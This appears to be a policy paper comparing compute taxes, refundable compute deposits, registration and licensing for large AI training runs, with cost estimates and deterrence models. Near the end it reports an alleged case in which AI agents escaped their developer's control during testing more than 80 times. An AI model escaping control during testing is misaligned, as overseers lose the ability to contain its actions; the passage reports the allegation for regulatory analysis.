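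Many economists dislike taxing compute at all. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, begins with a standard result in tax theory, that governments should tax final products rather than the inputs used to make them. A tax on compute would raise the cost of drug discovery, weather forecasting and everything else that depends on it. Data centres are also capital, and Albrecht argues that a tax on mobile capital lowers workers' wages. Compute may also benefit people who do not pay for it, for example by making later chips cheaper, which could justify a subsidy instead of a tax. He is wary of that argument because people can claim side benefits for almost anything.

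His practical objections are that legislators could not define taxable compute without leaving loopholes or taxing every processor, that the tax would raise little money, and that training would move to countries such as Canada or the Gulf states. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology think tank ITIF, adds that AI is unlikely to cause the mass unemployment the tax is supposed to address.

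Some supporters want a tax because they expect it to reduce the use of compute. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate whom Albrecht quotes, called the tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI taxes could also compensate people who bear AI's costs and pay for its oversight. Companies already know how to file taxes, and tax offices already have auditors. Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Faivre and Cen accept that measurement problems, relocation and lost innovation are real limits.

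Irwin and colleagues would apply their token tax only to final consumers, to avoid taxing an input. They rate a FLOP tax as equally easy to audit but riskier for innovation. Albrecht argues that exempting business customers turns this kind of tax into an ordinary sales tax on AI services.

### What would change if the tax were refundable?

The objection about taxing inputs becomes much weaker. A drug company that attests to its compute gets the whole charge back, so its only added costs are the paperwork and the interest on the deposit. If the company borrows at 8% and waits six months, a $3.8 million deposit costs it about $150,000 in interest. The objection about capital also becomes much weaker, unless the chip seller collects the deposit. In that case, a buyer of 100,000 chips would need about $500 million for the deposit before opening the data centre.

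A refund also makes the definition less critical, though it does not remove the problem. The law could charge for every hour of use of certain powerful chips, whether or not the work was AI. A company could not avoid the charge by relabelling its work, and a climate laboratory could recover what it paid. But the laboratory would have to file a claim, and officials would need a second definition to decide what counts as acceptable proof. Most customers would not have to file claims if the law exempted those who rent too few chips to train a large model.

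Making the charge refundable strengthens the critics' point about revenue. If every company complied, the scheme would raise no money to support displaced workers or pay for inspectors. Keeping 2% of each deposit would bring in $76,000 from the Llama run, which might cover the cheaper checks. The scheme might also be harder to pass through budget reconciliation, because Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other purpose.

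A refundable charge would not satisfy Johnson either, because it would tax companies for keeping their compute use secret rather than for using compute, and those that got their money back would automate at nearly the same speed.

A refundable deposit gives developers an extra reason to move abroad if they want to hide a training run, but little reason if they expect a refund. Cicala and colleagues found a similar effect when they modelled steel exports from Brazil to rich countries. Clean producers obtained certificates and served the taxed market, while dirtier ones expanded to supply everyone else. With careful limits on who could certify, the certification scheme achieved nearly three-quarters of the benefit of a worldwide carbon tax. Without limits, it did slightly worse than an ordinary border tax. If one country charged deposits alone, it could therefore end up with well-documented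 training at home and more undocumented training abroad.

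## What does reporting or claiming cost a developer?

Under any of the three designs, even an honest developer can have to spend staff time, pay fees, disclose secrets, and wait. A refund returns its deposit but doesn't make up for the time it spent on the claim.

The staff time needed to document a training run depends little on the run's size. Recording the chips and dates takes an engineer about as long for a run of 10^25 FLOP as for one of 10^26, although a company with more runs has more to record. But some evidence slows the training itself, and that loss is a percentage of the run. The authority can charge every developer the same fee or charge larger ones more. The harm from disclosure depends on how much a developer reveals and how many people see it. A small company with one good idea could lose more from a leak than a large company would.

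Idle chips cost as much to rent as busy ones, so delay costs more for runs that use more chips. Delay is the main expense under a licence, as in the earlier example of 65,000 chips sitting idle at $3.1 million a day, and costs almost nothing under registration. Under a refundable charge, the developer waits for a refund instead of permission. For the Llama-sized run, a dispute that delayed the $3.8 million refund for 18 months would cost about $456,000 in interest at 8%.

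### Official estimates of the burden

The best official figure comes from a proposed US reporting rule that never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in the proposal (Federal Register, 2024) that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on its survey. It expected zero to 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies".

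The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) divided 5,000 by 15 and concluded that the Bureau expected each company to spend at most 333 hours a year. But 333 hours is the lowest average consistent with the estimate. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours, and if only one did, it would spend all 5,000.

After surveying its members, the Chamber objected that the estimate was too low. It said a report would need input from lawyers and from the people who manage the computing infrastructure, build and test the models, and forecast customer demand. This is plausible, but the Chamber gave no figure of its own.

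At an assumed $150 an hour, 333 hours of staff time per company would cost about $50,000 a year, and the 5,000 hours across all 15 companies would cost $750,000. Renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Even if the true cost of staff time were five times the estimate, each company would spend about $250,000 a year, or less than 0.2% of the cost of one such run. Staff time is therefore a weak objection to registration at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

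The Bureau's deadlines might have been more of a nuisance. A company would have had 30 days to give its first answers, then 14 days to correct an incomplete answer or seven to clarify a complete one, and the cycle could have started again every quarter. But companies would not have had to repeat what they had reported in the Bureau's pilot survey, and a company with no changes could have sent a short notice.

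ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) raised a different concern, that reporting could burden open-source projects most because they don't fit ordinary ideas of ownership. The Bureau's definition of a company covered "any other organized group of persons", including universities. A loose group of volunteers could therefore have had to report without a legal department or even an obvious person to sign. This was unlikely to arise at 10^26 FLOP, since few volunteer groups have the $140 million needed for a training run of that size, but it would matter under a much lower threshold.

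The European Union has no comparable figure for its two-week notice. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put the cost of compliance at roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk AI system worth €170,000. That estimate doesn't cover the duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added later. The notice should be cheap because it needs little more than a compute estimate. Providers will spend far more on the technical documentation.

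### A year of filings in New York

The disclosure statement takes the least work of the filings that New York's RAISE Act requires, because its contents rarely change. The others include quarterly risk summaries, reports on new models and any incident reports. A large developer must also review its public safety framework every year and publish any materially changed version, with the reasons for the change, within 30 days.

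The National Law Review advises companies to divide this work among their safety, engineering, security, legal and finance staff, and to rehearse for an incident. Most of these tasks recur whether or not a company starts a large training run that year.

The fee could cost a developer more than the paperwork. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* describes the fee as a "required share" of all the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. According to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, the state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the Act.

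If the state recovered all of that from five developers in equal shares, each would pay about $2.1 million. The New York State Senate's text calls for "pro rata" shares but does not specify what they should be proportional to. If shares were proportional to revenue, and one developer had revenue of $500 million while the other four had $20 billion each, the smallest would pay about $65,000 and the others about $2.6 million each. The method of dividing the bill would therefore affect the smallest developer's costs far more than the length of any form.

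### Filing the same facts twice

Morrison Foerster notes that New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer covered by both states' laws can publish each document once. New York also accepts a transparency report as part of a larger document, such as the system card many developers already publish with a new model.

Confidential filings are harder to combine. The company sends its internal-risk summaries to separate agencies in New York and California, which makes eight submissions a year on the usual schedule. After an incident, it could write one report by New York's earlier deadline and send it to both states, though it might have to correct the report as it learned more.

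The compute total is harder to reuse because the EU and the American states differ on what counts toward it, most clearly for synthetic data. A company close to the thresholds may need two calculations and a lawyer's opinion on each.

New York lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's own rules only for incident reports, and only once the state's office has designated that standard. The developer must declare to the office that it will follow the standard, and must still send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities. The Act's other duties apply in addition to those imposed elsewhere, so a filing with the EU or California doesn't replace one in New York.

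Each new state reporting law adds work for a developer, whose lawyers have another portal to deal with and another set of definitions to compare. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with his policy. For compute reporting, "conflicting" is too strong, because a developer can satisfy both New York and California by meeting the stricter deadline.

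### Evidence from research tax credits

The closest documented parallel to claiming is tax relief for research. A company describes work that officials did not see, states what it cost and asks for money.

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, examined a random sample of claims for research and development tax relief and estimated that error and fraud made up 16.7% of the relief for 2020–21, or £1.13 billion. The rate was 24.4% in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies and 3.6% in the one used mostly by large companies. HMRC's earlier estimate, made without the random sample, was several times lower. A compute authority that checked only suspicious claims could likewise be badly wrong about the rest.

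HMRC responded by asking for more information. Since August 2023, a company has had to support each claim with a form that describes its projects, the scientific or technological uncertainty in each and the money it spent. The form also names a senior officer responsible for the claim and any adviser who helped. Companies that are new to the relief, or haven't claimed recently, must usually tell HMRC that they plan to claim within six months of the end of the accounting period. If they miss that deadline, they lose the relief even if the research was genuine.

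The number of claims fell by about a quarter in 2023–24, while the total value of the relief stayed roughly level, so most of the missing claims must have been small. Some of the companies that stopped claiming probably had no valid claim, and others may have decided that a valid one was no longer worth the trouble. The government had also cut the rate of relief for small companies, so the forms alone do not explain the fall.

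From January 2022, the US Internal Revenue Service required five kinds of information from companies that claimed the research credit on an amended return. In June 2024, it dropped two of them: the names of the people who did each piece of research and what each person had tried to discover. Companies had found these details especially hard to reconstruct years later.

Many small British companies pay an adviser a percentage of the relief instead of a fixed fee. This makes small claims affordable, but the adviser earns more from an inflated claim and has little reason to spend long on a small one.

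Compute claims would involve similar paperwork to research claims, but errors should be rarer. A cloud provider already records chip-hours, whereas deciding whether a project counts as research takes judgement. Tens of thousands of companies claim research relief in Britain, while an authority that set a high threshold for compute might receive few enough claims to examine every one. However, a developer that skips a compute claim loses its own money, whereas a company that skips a research claim only misses a payment from the state.

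### The break-even size

Suppose claiming costs a developer a fixed $200,000 and the refund is the invented $1 per 10^19 FLOP. Claiming pays only if the refund is larger than the cost, which means the developer must have used more than:

200,000 × 10^19 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

An honest developer below that level would lose less by forfeiting its deposit than by claiming it back. The table compares what developers of different sizes lose if each takes the cheaper option, assuming a chip costs $2 an hour.

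| Training compute | Chip rental | Deposit | Cheaper choice | Loss | Loss as a share of rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^23 FLOP | $0.7 million | $50,000 | Forfeit | $50,000 | 7% |
| 2 × 10^24 FLOP | $2.8 million | $200,000 | Either | $200,000 | 7% |
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | $1 million | Claim | $200,000 | 1.4% |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | $53 million | $3.8 million | Claim | $200,000 | 0.4% |
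| 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | $10 million | Claim | $200,000 | 0.14% |

All five developers are honest, but the smallest pays 50 times the rate of the largest. A refundable charge with a fixed claiming cost is therefore an ordinary compute tax on small developers, with all the drawbacks economists see in such a tax.

A higher charge would lower the break-even size. At $10 per 10^19 FLOP, the break-even size would be 2 × 10^23 FLOP, but developers below that would forfeit an amount equal to as much as 71% of their chip rental costs. An uncertain refund raises the break-even size. If honest claims succeed only 80% of the time, claiming pays above 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

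The cost of technical evidence matters even more, because it grows with the size of the run. Renting chips costs about $14 per 10^19 FLOP, so evidence that adds 2% to the cost of training costs 28 cents for each dollar refunded. That raises the break-even size to about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Evidence that adds 10% costs $1.40 for each dollar refunded, so no developer of any size would claim. Some zero-knowledge methods might cost that much, in which case the government would have to choose cheaper evidence or a higher charge.

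Faivre and Cen argue that even small firms can often meet new tax obligations without hiring another compliance team, because they already file taxes. This argument is convincing for a charge that appears on a cloud bill, but less so for the refund, since a company's accountant is unlikely to know how to attest to a training run.

An exemption would remove the problem for small developers. If the charge began at 10^25 FLOP, the smallest claimant would lose about 1.4% of its rental cost. The exemption should depend on all the compute that a company and its affiliates buy in a year, because a per-run limit would encourage developers to split their runs. But the government would get no attestations from exempt developers, including any that trained specialised biological models, which can be dangerous even at low compute.

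Automatic refunds would keep small developers in the scheme. A cloud provider could report the customer's identity and chip-hours, and the tax office could return the deposit without a claim. If a provider spent $1 million on the software and served 1,000 such customers, the cost would be $1,000 each, and the break-even size would fall to 10^22 FLOP. But the provider's report would show only who rented the chips and for how long, so a small customer could get its money back without explaining what it had trained.

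### Who has to prove what

| Design | Who must prove what | When | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration with penalties | The authority must prove that a developer had to file and did not, or filed false information | After the suspected breach | The developer pays nothing |
| Training licence | The developer must prove that its precautions are adequate | Before training | The developer cannot train |
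| Refundable charge | The developer must prove how it used its compute | After training | The developer loses its deposit |
| Refundable credit | The developer must prove how it used its compute | After training | The developer receives no payment |

A law can depart from these usual positions. The EU's scheme is mostly registration, but a provider whose model crosses the threshold has to present arguments if it wants to avoid the stricter duties.

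The burden of proof matters most when an honest developer's evidence is incomplete. Suppose a storage failure destroys half of a developer's checkpoints. Under registration, an authority would still need other evidence of a breach before it could impose a penalty. Under a refundable charge, the developer could lose half its deposit. An honest developer therefore has to set up its record-keeping before the run begins, even though it claims the refund afterwards. Part of the cost of claiming comes when a small company is least sure that its model will work.

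A law could reduce the burden on developers with missing records by accepting other evidence, such as a provider's usage records in place of checkpoints. The authority would have to require developers to explain the loss, or they would deliberately lose the records that make them look worst.

### Ways to lower the burden

An authority could accept existing records, such as cloud bills, system cards and tax records. McKernon and colleagues would similarly build their registry mostly from existing information. Reusing records saves the most staff time, but nobody designed them to reveal hidden training. For example, a system card describes only a model that the company chose to release.

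The Chamber asked for annual reports instead of quarterly ones. This would reduce the work but weaken the advance notice that was the main strength of the Bureau's proposal. A developer that reported its plans for the next six months every quarter would normally disclose a run before it began. If it reported once a year and still covered only the next six months, it could start a 90-day run in the eighth month and finish it before the next report. Annual reporting would therefore need a separate notice whenever plans changed.

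ITIF would instead change the trigger for reporting from compute to a model's performance, which would spare developers of large but harmless models. However, an authority can't measure performance until there is a model to test, so most notices would arrive during or after training. Developers near the limit would also have to pay for tests to find out whether they needed to report.

McKernon and colleagues want national registries to follow international standards, so that a developer could prepare one set of facts for several governments. A common portal could also send each authority the fields it needs, but authorities would then no longer receive separately prepared accounts to compare. If the portal's definition of training compute left out synthetic data, every government's records would omit it. New York's rule on federal incident reports is a sensible compromise, because the developer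 writes one report and the state still gets its own copy.

Cloud providers could file reports on behalf of the developers who rent their chips. Providers can spread the cost of reporting across many customers, and small developers usually rent, so this would help the companies that need it most. It would not help a developer with its own data centre. It would also leave an authority with only the provider's account, and no separate statement from the developer to check against the provider's bill. Large customers could file their own accounts as well, which would keep some of that check.

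Federal law would have protected the confidentiality of answers to the Bureau's survey, but the Chamber still asked for an explicit exemption from public-records requests. New York exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries from its public-records law, but the exemption doesn't mention the disclosure statement. Only authorised staff may see the reports and summaries, though the office may share them with other government bodies.

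If an authority keeps reports confidential, developers can more safely reveal their chips, data and plans, and the authority can more easily demand fuller reports. But confidentiality also hides the reports from the people best placed to notice a lie, such as former employees, competitors and independent researchers. The authority could publish each run's developer, approximate compute and date after a delay, and keep the design and data confidential. Outsiders could then notice a missing run, though perhaps only after the developer had finished it.

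## Which design gives a developer reason to comply?

A developer that cares only about money will comply when complying costs less than the alternatives. The model below compares the designs on that assumption, for one run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. All of its numbers are invented:

- filing or claiming costs *k* = $0.2 million;
- the duties that go with it, such as safety tests and secure records, cost *s* = $2 million;
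- the fine for a missing or false filing is *F* = $1 million;
- the refund is *R* = $3.8 million.

### The detection rate each design needs

Under registration, a developer that files and carries out its duties spends $2.2 million. A developer that stays silent pays the fine only if the authority finds it, which happens with probability *p*. Complying is cheaper when:

p × F > k + s

A $1 million fine gives a developer no financial reason to comply at any detection rate, because even one certain to be caught would rather pay $1 million than $2.2 million. With a $20 million fine, an 11% chance of detection is enough.

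The $1 million fine equals California's maximum per violation, which also applies to materially false statements about compliance, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that Illinois will allow up to $3 million for later violations. A developer that broke several duties could owe several fines, so the total might exceed what it saved by not complying.

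Suppose that under a licence, waiting for approval costs another $5 million, bringing the total cost of complying to $7.2 million. A developer caught training without a licence pays the $1 million fine and also loses a run worth $100 million. A detection rate of about 7% (7.2 ÷ 101) is then enough to make the expected penalty match the cost of complying. The value of the run is also invented, but *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approval regulation, put the capital needed to train a leading model at around $100 million and rising.

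Under a refundable charge, the developer has already paid a deposit when it decides whether to claim a refund. An honest claim costs $2.2 million and recovers $3.8 million, so the developer is $1.6 million better off claiming. A developer that never claims loses the whole deposit, and nobody has to detect the failure to claim, provided that the developer paid the charge when it bought its chips or cloud time.

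The developer could also claim the refund without carrying out the duties. If the authority catches the lie, with probability *q*, the developer loses the refund and pays the fine. Honesty is at least as cheap when:

q × (R + F) ≥ s

The authority therefore has to catch about 42% of false claims (2 ÷ 4.8).

A refundable credit of $3.8 million requires the same 42%, and an honest claim is worth the same $1.6 million, but the credit doesn't make a hidden run more expensive.

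| Design | How a developer might cheat | Loss if caught | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration, $1 million fine | Not filing | $1 million | Even 100% is too low |
| Registration, $20 million fine | Not filing | $20 million | 11% |
| Licence | Training without one | $101 million | 7% |
| Refundable charge, collected at purchase | Never claiming | $3.8 million, lost without being caught | 0% |
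| Refundable charge, collected at purchase | Claiming falsely | $4.8 million | 42% |
| Refundable charge, on the developer's own tax return | Not declaring the run | $4.8 million | 46% |

### Changing the penalty or the collection point

These results depend far more on the penalty than on what a scheme is called. The licence needs only a low detection rate because an unlicensed developer who is caught loses a $100 million training run. If a registration law imposed the same loss, the required rate would fall to about 2%, since a registered developer does not have to wait for approval. Without that loss, the licence would give developers no reason to comply at any detection rate, because a $1 million fine is much smaller than the $7.2 million cost of complying.

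The $100 million loss also depends on the authority finding the run early and being able to make the developer give up the model. If the developer has already earned most of the model's value and stands to lose only $20 million plus the fine, the required detection rate rises from 7% to 34%.

The refundable charge's effectiveness depends just as heavily on where the government collects it. If developers declare their own compute on a tax return, a developer with a hidden run pays no deposit. The authority then has to find 46% of hidden runs instead of 11%.

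*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes that would fall on data centre operators, cloud providers, chip importers, AI companies or their business customers. A tax on imported chips is due before any training, whereas a tax on an AI company's revenue is due only when the company sells something. A refund of the revenue tax would therefore give the company no reason to report a model it kept for itself.

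Senator Wyden's draft tax on receipts from data centre services comes fairly close to the right collection point, but a developer that trains in its own building may have no such receipts, depending on how the final text treats internal use. In *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), the law firm Akin says that some version of a federal data centre tax is a real prospect, partly because Wyden will chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027.

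### Missing filings and false claims

Under registration, the authority has to look for companies that have told it nothing. If it instead collects a charge when chips are purchased, those companies have already paid, and it can concentrate on companies that have filed a signed claim for a refund. It knows their names and chip-hours, and can hold the money until it is satisfied with the claim. Checking these claims is easier than searching for unregistered companies, although the authority has to succeed more often.

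A larger fine for lying would lower the share of false claims the authority has to catch, to about 8% if the fine were $20 million. Registration has a similar problem, since a developer can file a false statement and skip the duties. To deter false filings, the authority would have to catch 10% of them with a $20 million fine, and it could not deter them at all with a $1 million fine.

Audits do not expose every lie. If an audit exposes a false claim 80% of the time, the authority has to audit 52% of claims to catch 42% of the false ones. With 20 claims a year, that is 11 audits, and the authority could reasonably audit all 20.

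A developer can also lie about only part of its compute. Suppose it uses 20% of its compute to train a secret model and claims that it spent those chip-hours serving customers. If it would lose only that share of its refund when caught, it risks $760,000 plus the $1 million fine. That is less than the $2 million it saves by skipping the duties for that model, so no audit rate would deter it. The rules would have to require a developer to forfeit its whole refund for a deliberate lie about any part of its compute, which brings the required audit rate back to 42%.

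Such a harsh rule makes mistakes by the auditor more serious. If audits wrongly condemn a fraction *e* of honest claims, the condition becomes:

(q − e) × (R + F) ≥ s

Audits must therefore reject false claims at least 42 percentage points more often than honest ones. An authority that rejected every claim would catch every false one, but it would give developers no reason to be honest.

### The detection rate is a choice

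The model treats the chance of detection as fixed, but an authority chooses how thoroughly to audit. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether companies have removed data from their AI systems, makes detection depend on the audit's intensity. A more intensive audit catches more violations but costs the auditor more.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses almost the same inequality for data protection, but adds the company's loss of reputation to the fine. In its example, complying costs 100 million rupees a year, while a punished company loses 2.5 billion in fines and 1 billion in reputation. The company complies if the chance of a breach that the regulator detects and punishes is above 2.9%. The analysis concludes that detection capacity matters more than the size of the fine. That follows when the fine is 25 times the cost of complying, but in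 the compute model the fine is less than half the cost, so hiring more inspectors would not help until legislators raised the fine.

Raising the fine can reduce inspections instead of cheating. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes this "paradox of penalties" in games where the inspector also decides how often to inspect. A larger penalty makes cheating less attractive, so the inspector can inspect less, and in equilibrium the amount of cheating depends only on the inspector's own costs and rewards. With a $20 million fine, the developer in the model is indifferent between complying and cheating at a detection rate of 11%. With a $40 million fine, that rate drops to 5.5%, and a cost-conscious authority might cut inspections until detection falls to that level.

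In laboratory experiments, people inspected less when punishments were higher, but offenders also responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts. An authority could avoid much of the problem by publicly committing to an audit rate, and a legislature could help by fixing the audit budget in advance.

### Foreign compute

A developer that rents chips in a country with no charge has no deposit to recover, so the refund gives it no reason to report. In the model, an honest developer saves $2.2 million by renting abroad. Renting the chips for this run costs about $53 million, so moving would still save money if a foreign provider's price were up to 4% higher.

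Emissions trading has the same difficulty. Bornstein and Bedi note that many leading schemes give companies free pollution allowances, partly to stop them moving to places with laxer rules. A refund similarly returns the charge to an honest developer but does not cover the cost of carrying out the duties.

Registration can apply more widely, because a legislature can attach the duty to the company or to the market where it sells the model. A developer that trains abroad for European customers still has to notify the European Commission. But the authority will find it harder to detect a run in a foreign data centre, and the $20 million fine deters developers only if the detection rate stays above 11%.

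In November 2026, President Trump said that American technology companies that build data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax", according to the Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He gave no details and had not yet told his officials about it. Such a tax could reduce the advantage of building abroad, but a company might still rent chips from a foreign owner.

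### Developers in a hurry

Suppose the duties delay a release by two days and each day is worth $2 million to the developer. Complying would then cost $6.2 million, so the developer would rather lose its $3.8 million deposit. A false claim would be even better for the developer, because no audit rate could deter it if the fine were $1 million. A $20 million fine would deter false claims if the authority caught 25% of them, but the developer could still forfeit its deposit and train without carrying out the duties.

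If a refundable charge is the only incentive, a developer in a hurry may willingly give up the refund rather than register. A government that wants every large run registered would therefore also have to keep registration compulsory. The charge would help enforce that duty, because the authority would already know who had paid it and never claimed the refund. A developer that bought compute at home could then no longer count on an 89% chance of escaping the fine for not filing.

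Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled how this kind of hurry affects safety. Two developers race for a large prize, and a developer that ignores precautions moves faster but risks a disaster that destroys its gains. If ignoring precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, then by their formulas, when the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, both developers would do better if both took precautions, but competition still favours ignoring them.

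In the model, careful developers can slow down careless rivals, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them, or speed up other careful developers by sharing knowledge or staff. Punishment could make development safer, but in some conditions it also held back innovation unnecessarily. Rewards avoided that problem. These rewards are speed rather than money, which suggests that faster official decisions might tempt a hurried developer more than a refund would. However, the model is very simple. It has only two developers at a time, and they learn only by imitating whoever is doing better.

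### Developers that cannot pay

A start-up with $3 million left can lose only that much to a $20 million fine, so the detection rate needed to make registering the better choice rises from 11% to 73%. Companies with so little money may also be the most willing to risk a hidden training run.

A deposit works better here because the government already has the money. If the start-up could not pay any fine, the authority would have to catch 53% of false claims (2 ÷ 3.8) instead of 42%. But a start-up has to raise the deposit up front, and an honest one may have to borrow it.

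Other sanctions, such as taking away an unlicensed developer's model, can apply even if the company is insolvent. TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’* reports on a bill with prison terms and "corporate death sentences", which presumably means closing the company. An executive with no money has as much reason as a rich one to avoid prison, though courts should require stronger proof to imprison someone than to withhold a refund.

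### Staying just below a threshold

A threshold creates a sudden jump in cost. Suppose the duties begin at 10^25 FLOP and a developer plans a run of 1.1 × 10^25. The last 10^24 FLOP costs $1.4 million in chip rental and triggers duties that cost $2.2 million, so the developer pays more than two and a half times the usual price for it. It may well stop at 9.9 × 10^24 instead. Stopping there is legal, so even a developer that would never file a false statement might do it. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the duties add less than 2% to the cost of going past the threshold, and hardly any developer would give up 90% of its compute to avoid them.

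Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are fairly hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods generally gets a less capable and less risky model. An exam score is easier to manipulate. Heim and colleagues add that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above current models, a developer would need to split a next-generation run among more than ten providers to keep each one's share below it.

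These arguments weaken as the frontier moves away from the threshold. In January 2026, Bornstein and Bedi wrote that the largest training runs were rapidly approaching 10^27 FLOP, far above both the EU and the New York thresholds. The developers most tempted to stay below a threshold are therefore those behind the frontier. They can also make up for some of the missing compute by building on an existing model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that a developer can get the abilities of a larger model this way while the new compute it uses stays below the threshold.

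Another way is to spend more compute on inference, to which none of the threshold regimes examined in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches a duty.

A charge per FLOP removes the jump in the deposit. At $1 per 10^19 FLOP, another 10^24 FLOP adds $100,000 whether the developer has already used 9 × 10^24 or 9 × 10^25. If the charge covers all chip-hours, moving work from training to inference doesn't reduce it. But with the cost of the duties included, a claim breaks even at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^24.

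An exemption for smaller runs can bring back the jump in what a developer owes. If the charge starts at 10^25 FLOP and then applies to the whole run, the developer owes $1 million as soon as the run crosses that threshold. Charging only for compute above the threshold avoids the jump, but a run must then reach 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP before claiming is worthwhile.

A threshold gives developers a reason to understate their training compute, whereas a refundable charge gives them a reason to account for as much compute as possible. A country with both requirements could compare the two filings, although a developer might try to satisfy both by describing some of its training as inference.

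### What a higher compute price does to safety

A compute charge might also change how much developers spend on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a prize, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. In their model:

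performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Here *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster. The key parameter, *θ*, measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe.

If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, doubling both kinds of compute multiplies those odds by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). With *θ* = 0.5, the odds improve by about 19%. With *θ* = 2, they fall by about 29%, because the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it, so more expensive compute makes the world safer. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues found that a higher price increases safety only if *θ* > *α*/*β*.

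Nobody knows whether that is true of real AI systems. Jensen and colleagues say there is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. They cite one experiment, in which helpful and harmless language models scaled similarly, as a possible sign that cheaper compute would increase safety. They also tested their result rather than proving it, solving the model by computer for many combinations of values and accepting a claim if it held for all of them. Compute is the model's only input. Developers cannot enter or leave the race, so the model cannot show whether a charge would drive some of them out.

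The results are less intuitive when developers pay different prices. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful. A modest subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often reduces safety, because its rival takes less care in order to catch up. A refundable credit that only some developers could afford to claim would be a modest subsidy of that kind.

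A refundable charge barely changes the price for developers that claim the refund, so this result is little evidence for or against such a charge. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the paper's authors, says that price changes alone do not look especially promising, and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably be much better. This favours paying a refund only after a real check, but the summary suggested the discount as a direction for further research, and the 2023 model did not test it.

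### When non-compliant providers exclude themselves

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) asked when a regulator can design a market that every compliant provider wants to enter and every non-compliant one avoids. In their scheme, a provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence sets how much the provider can earn, up to a fixed cap, based on how its model performs on tests.

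The menu must be set so that a non-compliant provider expects to earn less than its fee whichever licence it picks, while a compliant provider expects to earn more than its fee from at least one licence. In the simplest version, a provider earns the cap if it passes a test and nothing if it fails. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, as in one experiment, a non-compliant provider may pass no more than 6% of the time (15 ÷ 250).

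A proof shows that such a menu exists only if the test results that count as non-compliant form a closed, convex set. Convexity means that if two models break the rule, any random mixture of them must break it too. Closure means that the set includes its boundary.

Suppose the rule requires more than 50% on each of two tests. One model scores 90% and 30%, and another scores 30% and 90%, so both fail. But a provider that sends each question to one of them at random averages 60% on both tests and passes without improving either model. In one of the paper's experiments, a provider that mixed three forbidden types of result got a profitable licence from a regulator that tested only for each type separately. It did not get one when the regulator also treated every mixture as forbidden.

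Checklists often have this weakness, because a provider breaks the rule if it fails any item. The regulator can forbid all the mixtures, but will then turn away some compliant providers. It can instead combine the items into a weighted average, which avoids the problem but lets a good result on one item make up for a bad one on another. A refund that required an accurate compute total, a safety test and complete records would raise the same question.

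The theorem does not apply directly to compute registration. Singh and colleagues assume that the regulator sees only a model's outputs, which do not reveal training compute. They also assume that each provider is rational and that its decision does not depend on what its rivals do. Most importantly, their regulator controls how much a provider can earn, whereas a compute authority controls only the deposit, and a developer that loses its deposit can keep selling the model.

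### Reputation and customers

A developer caught in a lie can lose far more than the fine. If the chance of detection is 10% and the fine is $1 million, registration works in the model once a scandal would cost the developer more than $21 million on top of the fine. A loss of that size is plausible for a company that depends on investors and large customers.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how such losses can arise. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued over the Hugging Face attack and alleged that the company had misled the public about its safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered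 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

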